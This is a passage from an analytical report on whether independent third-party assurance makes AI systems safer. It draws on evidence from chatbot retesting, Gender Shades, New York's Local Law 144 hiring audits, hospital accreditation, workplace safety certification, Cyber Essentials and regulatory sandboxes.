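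Chatbot scores are harder to check than pollution readings because two honest testers may write different questions, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. The second tester should first repeat the original questions and regrade some of the original answers, which would expose invented or badly graded results. It should then add its own questions to find out whether the original set was too easy. The bank has to keep the tested version of the chatbot available until this work is finished.

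One repeat test will not reveal a slight bias. If the first tester reports 96% and the second finds 94%, each from 500 questions, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance, because its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 1.4 percentage points. If the gap is averaged over 20 such pairs of tests, its standard error falls to about 0.3 points. An average gap of two points would then be strong evidence that the first tester is lenient, provided the second tester's questions were no harder than they should be.

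Singapore's sandbox added 13 tests in roughly its first ten months, so repeating one in five would have meant about three extra tests. At 50 to 100 hours each and the illustrative rate of S$200 an hour, the repeats would have cost S$30,000 to S$60,000 in total. Collecting 20 pairs of results for any one firm would take years, but even a few checks could expose obvious leniency, and no firm would know which of its tests would be repeated. The deployers' scores could stay private if the foundation saw only the difference between the two results.

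## Does independent assurance make systems safer?

A tester can give the bank in the running example an accurate report on its chatbot, but borrowers benefit only if the chatbot then misleads fewer of them. Almost nobody has measured whether outside assurance makes AI systems safer. Researchers have studied the question more often in hospitals, factories and computer security, with mixed results.

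### What would count as evidence

Suppose 20 banks hire outside firms to test their loan chatbots, and over the next year their share of wrong answers falls from 4% to 2%. The tests may deserve little of the credit, because foundation models also improved during the year. If the share at 20 untested banks fell from 5% to 3.5% over the same period, a drop of 1.5 points happened without any outside test. The estimated effect of testing is the difference between the two changes:

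(2 − 4) − (3.5 − 5) = −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 percentage points

This calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the tests, which is doubtful if the tested banks volunteered. A bank that pays for an outside test probably also has capable staff and managers who worry about complaints, so its chatbot might have improved faster anyway. Researchers can match each tested bank with an untested one of similar size, but they can't easily match banks on how careful they are. Choosing the tested banks by lottery solves this problem because it puts roughly equal numbers of careful banks in both groups.

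The researchers also have to count the harm the same way in both groups. A certified bank may look harder for wrong answers and so record more of them, which would make certification seem harmful. The researchers should also measure the harm as directly as possible. The number of customers who paid an unexpected fee is better evidence than a test score, which a bank can raise by tuning its chatbot to the test.

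No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this kind of comparison for third-party AI assurance. The closest recent evidence is reports of outsiders finding faults that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in testing that developers dealt with before release. They also suggest that developers may invest in safeguards earlier if they expect an outside review.

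Fixing a fault before release makes a system safer. But nobody knows whether the developer's own staff would soon have found the same fault without a comparison to systems that weren't independently tested. A good comparison may be impossible for frontier models, because there are few leading developers and several already give the institutes access.

### Companies named in a public audit

The best direct evidence about AI is several years old. In 2018, the study Gender Shades tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with anyone else. The researchers told the companies about the results, then published them and named the companies.

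*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each company's software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in the first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
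| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates across all groups fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and the gaps between men and women and between people with lighter and darker skin narrowed.

The two "not tested" cells are the study's main weakness. Amazon and Kairos may have started out even worse and improved too, and the researchers did not choose the first audit's three companies at random. Still, ordinary progress is an unlikely explanation for such large improvements, because in August 2018 Amazon and Kairos were making mistakes about as often as the named companies had in the first audit.

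The named companies also knew that the test used photographs of members of parliament from several countries, so their software could have improved more on official portraits than on, say, shop camera footage. Raji and Buolamwini measured error rates, so they could not tell whether the software harmed fewer people.

These auditors did not depend on the companies for money or access, and anyone could read the results. Assessments under Singapore's sandbox rules differ on all these points, because the deployer chooses the tester, grants access and can keep the scores private. The improvement at IBM, Microsoft and Megvii is therefore good evidence for public audits but weaker evidence for confidential ones.

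### New York's law on hiring tools

Unlike Singapore and the UK, New York City requires outside audits of some AI. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check them for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

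The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule corresponds to a ratio of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

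The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

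An employer that dislikes its audit result might also decide not to publish it, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the fines. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Withheld audits may help explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8.

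Gerchick and colleagues then collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They judged the audits inadequate as tests of bias, partly because many applicants' sex or race was missing. Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84, which looks acceptable. Another 50 applicants left the question blank, and the tool advanced ten of them. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women is 52 out of 150, or about 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

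Some employers and auditors overwrote each yearly audit report by posting the new one at the same web address, and the city keeps no central archive. The audits therefore don't reliably show whether each tool becomes fairer over time. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it, or made it harder to monitor.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where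 the department had found one. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The employers' duties were still in place in mid-2026, according to National Law Review (2026). The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

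Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but a higher compliance rate would not show that hiring had become fairer, because an employer can comply fully while using a tool that favours men. The planned study of employees could reveal more if the city collects comparable figures from before and after the audits.

### Accredited hospitals

Independent assurance has a longer history in fields other than AI, so researchers there have had time to count deaths and injuries. In many countries, for example, an outside body reviews hospitals against standards for care and management. Health services call this accreditation, but in conformity assessment terms it is closer to certification, because the reviewers examine the hospital itself.

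Lam and colleagues (BMJ, 2018) compared about 4,400 American hospitals using records of more than four million older patients. Among those admitted for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that state inspectors had reviewed instead. The difference was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. For surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups.

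The result suggests that private accreditation protects patients about as well as government inspection, or slightly better. It does not show what would happen without an outside review, because every hospital in the study had one. The hospitals also differed in other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for differences recorded in their data.

Reviews of the wider research are more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. In Denmark and the US, for instance, patients were less likely to die at hospitals that met more of the accreditation standards. But a well-run hospital would probably meet more standards and have a lower death rate even if accreditation achieved nothing. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to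 be published, so these counts may overstate the benefits of accreditation.

Two South Korean studies of hospital accreditation each have half of the design needed to answer this question. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* has a comparison group but no measurements from before accreditation. Heart attack patients at accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days, but they did not leave hospital sooner or return less often. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compares the same hospitals before and after accreditation, without a comparison group, and reports that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell. Treatment for both has been improving for decades, so some of that fall would have happened anyway.

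Other research measures what staff do, which is easier to change than patient survival. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared hospitals on 16 measures of good care in 2004 and 2008 and found larger gains at accredited ones. Several of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, the body that accredited those hospitals. The equivalent for the bank would be a finding that certified banks retest their chatbots more often. That would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbots' answers improve.

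### Safety certificates and surprise inspections at work

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced, is the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001. Both are voluntary and set requirements for an organisation's procedures while letting it choose its own targets, and certifiers audit organisations against them in much the same way.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records with official American injury data. They found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries than similar workplaces that did not seek it. Because of this selection effect, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would exaggerate the benefit of certification.

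The researchers therefore also looked at what happened after certification. According to BSI, which sells this kind of certification, cases of injury and illness fell by about 20% in a sample of roughly 300 certified workplaces, compared with uncertified ones. BSI says the research was able to "conclusively prove" the standard's benefits.

That is too strong, because nobody assigned certificates at random. A company might seek one just after it hires a better safety manager, and the new manager could have caused the fall in injuries. Employers also record their own injuries, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety. Results elsewhere have been less clear. Among three certified companies in Iran, only one had a better safety record after certification, although three is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

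Even so, this is the best available reason to think that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might do some good, because it shows that a standard without a pass mark can be accompanied by a real fall in harm.

By contrast, California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or wages.

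Random choice makes this much stronger evidence than the study of certificates, even though its figure is smaller (9% compared with 20%). The gap does not show that certificates work better than inspections, because some of the 20% may come from the kind of company that seeks a certificate, and the two studies covered different workplaces.

The inspectors also differed from a bank's tester because they worked for the state, could impose fines, and were not chosen or paid by the employer. The study shows that outside checks can reduce harm when a regulator carries them out and can punish what it finds. The Gujarat experiment is the closest equivalent with private auditors, and a regulator backed them too.

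### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for basic protection against common cyberattacks. It requires five groups of technical controls, which include installing security updates promptly and limiting who has administrator rights. To get the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus, the more demanding version, adds independent tests of the organisation's computers.

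The UK government's main evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 figures showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. When the evaluation came out, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, gave a newer figure of 92% in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

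Claims are a good outcome to measure, because an organisation that makes one has usually suffered a real loss. But selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful organisations make 2 claims per 1,000 policies a year while careless ones make 12. If every certified organisation is careful and only a fifth of the others are, the uncertified group will average 10 claims per 1,000 (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12), and the certified group's rate of 2 will be 80% lower.

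These numbers are invented, and the truth is probably less extreme. But the certified organisations were certainly unusual. In early 2024, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations were certified, or fewer than 1%, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

Pye Tait Consulting also surveyed 606 organisations that held or had previously held a certificate. Most thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without it, though the consultants suspected this answer was somewhat overconfident. If the organisations were right, most of any attacks the controls prevented would have been prevented without certification.

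The survey offers less support for the minister's other claim, that organisations have fewer supplier incidents when they require suppliers to hold the certificate. Among 315 organisations that used the scheme to manage supplier risks, 8% had noticed a fall in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% could not say. The minister may have based the claim on other data.

There is firmer evidence for the five controls themselves. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet vulnerabilities examined, and none were mitigated without them. A Cyber Essentials certificate is valuable because it indicates that an organisation has protections known to work. Nobody has a comparable list of measures that would prevent nearly all of a chatbot's mistakes.

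### What evaluators have measured in sandboxes

Researchers have studied the FCA's original sandbox, which opened in 2016, more thoroughly than any newer AI scheme. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses the entry of financial technology firms in successive groups to study its effects. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half (for example, from 20% to 30%). They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

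The study addresses its own question carefully. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes access to capital as a key objective of sandboxes, so funding is a suitable outcome to measure. However, the FCA selects promising firms, which makes it hard to separate the sandbox's effect from the firms' existing quality. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms.

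Neither team tried to measure whether customers lost less money. An investor may back a firm because the regulator has looked at it, and the firm can spend the money on safer products or on advertising.

Demand for the FCA's help is another popular measure. According to the FCA, applications to its sandbox and a related advice service rose by 49% in a year, which shows that firms expect to gain something from taking part. AI Live Testing itself has no result yet, because the FCA's evaluation is due in early 2027.

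Outside evaluators have assessed each completed phase of the AI Airlock. For the second phase, described in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the research agency Woodnewton interviewed people, observed activities and collected questionnaires. Participants praised the workshops and the open discussion with the regulator, but found six months too short and wanted less administration. Their most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clearer guidance.

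The programme did not measure the devices' effect on patients, so it could not show whether any device reduced harm. The MHRA's "real-world testing" used old or synthetic records and kept the devices away from decisions about patients' care, which was the safe choice for unproven products.

One lesson from the Airlock is that counting errors only during a short trial could lead evaluators to overestimate the protection that human review provides. Doctors may check a device's suggestions less carefully as they get used to it being right, so one who catches most errors in the first month may catch fewer in the twelfth.

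Singapore's sandbox offers even less evidence on outcomes, because its organisers do not normally see the scores.

Funding, adoption and confidence can all rise while safety stays the same or gets worse. If a sandbox helps the bank's chatbot grow from 100,000 conversations a month to a million, and 2% of conversations still contain a wrong answer, the number of misled customers rises from 2,000 to 20,000 a month. Wider use can also help, for instance if the chatbot replaces a call centre that was wrong 5% of the time. Somebody has to count the wrong answers from both the chatbot and the call centre to know whether the change helped.

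Confidence is the riskiest substitute for evidence of safety. In the Cyber Essentials survey, 82% of users trusted the controls to protect them against common threats. That trust is mostly deserved, because there is good evidence that the controls work. A bank with a certified AI management system might feel just as confident with much less reason, and so check its chatbot less often.

### Conditions that recur, and how far AI meets them

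The cases in which harm or errors fell share some features. The table compares these cases with Local Law 144, for which nobody has shown an improvement.

| Case | What the assessor checked | What a poor result could cost | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, after reform | Measured pollution | Closure by the regulator | Pollution fell |
| Random inspections in California | Compliance with specific safety rules | Fines | Injuries fell by 9% |
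| OHSAS 18001 certificates | The employer's own safety procedures | The certificate, plus the usual costs of injuries | Injuries fell by about 20%, perhaps partly through selection |
| Gender Shades | Error rates on a published set of photographs | Public embarrassment and lost sales | Error rates fell |
| Local Law 144 | Selection rates by race and sex | A fine for not publishing, but none for a biased tool | Unknown |

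In each of the first four cases, firms had something to lose if they did badly. OHSAS 18001 is voluntary, but American employers already pay for injuries through insurance premiums, lost work and fines, and the certificate may have helped them avoid those costs.

A British bank is in a fairly similar position, since the FCA can punish it for misleading customers and the ombudsman can make it pay them back. But the incentive is weaker than it looks because a borrower who believes a wrong answer may never complain, unlike an injured worker, who knows about the injury. If the bank keeps its test results private, bad publicity will not make up for the missing complaints.

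The firms also knew how to reduce the harm, or could find out quickly. A factory can put a guard on a machine, and a face-analysis company can train its software on more photographs of darker-skinned women. The bank can likewise fix a fault in its document search or its instructions. If the fault is in the foundation model, the bank can add a filter, change supplier or complain, but it can't repair the model.

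An assessment of a chatbot probably protects people for less time than a factory inspection does, because the chatbot may have a new foundation model six months later, while the factory is usually much the same. Repeat assessments matter more for AI than they did in most of these cases, and neither Singapore's sandbox nor a private test guarantees them.

The last requirement is having enough outcomes to count, and ordinary AI applications meet it well. A busy chatbot produces more answers in a month than a factory has injuries in a century. But the effect of assurance could be modest. If it cut wrong answers by a tenth, roughly the reduction in injuries that inspections achieved, a 2% error rate, for example, would fall to 1.8%. Researchers would need about 73,000 graded answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In practice they would need more, because answers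 from one bank's chatbot tend to share the same faults.

Frontier models are a much worse fit. The harms that worry governments most, such as a major cyberattack, are rare or have never happened, so a year without one proves little about the quality of the audits. Researchers can count the faults that auditors find and measure how quickly developers fix them. These figures are useful, but like the measures of good care in hospitals, they describe what people did to prevent harm, and researchers still have to infer what effect it had.
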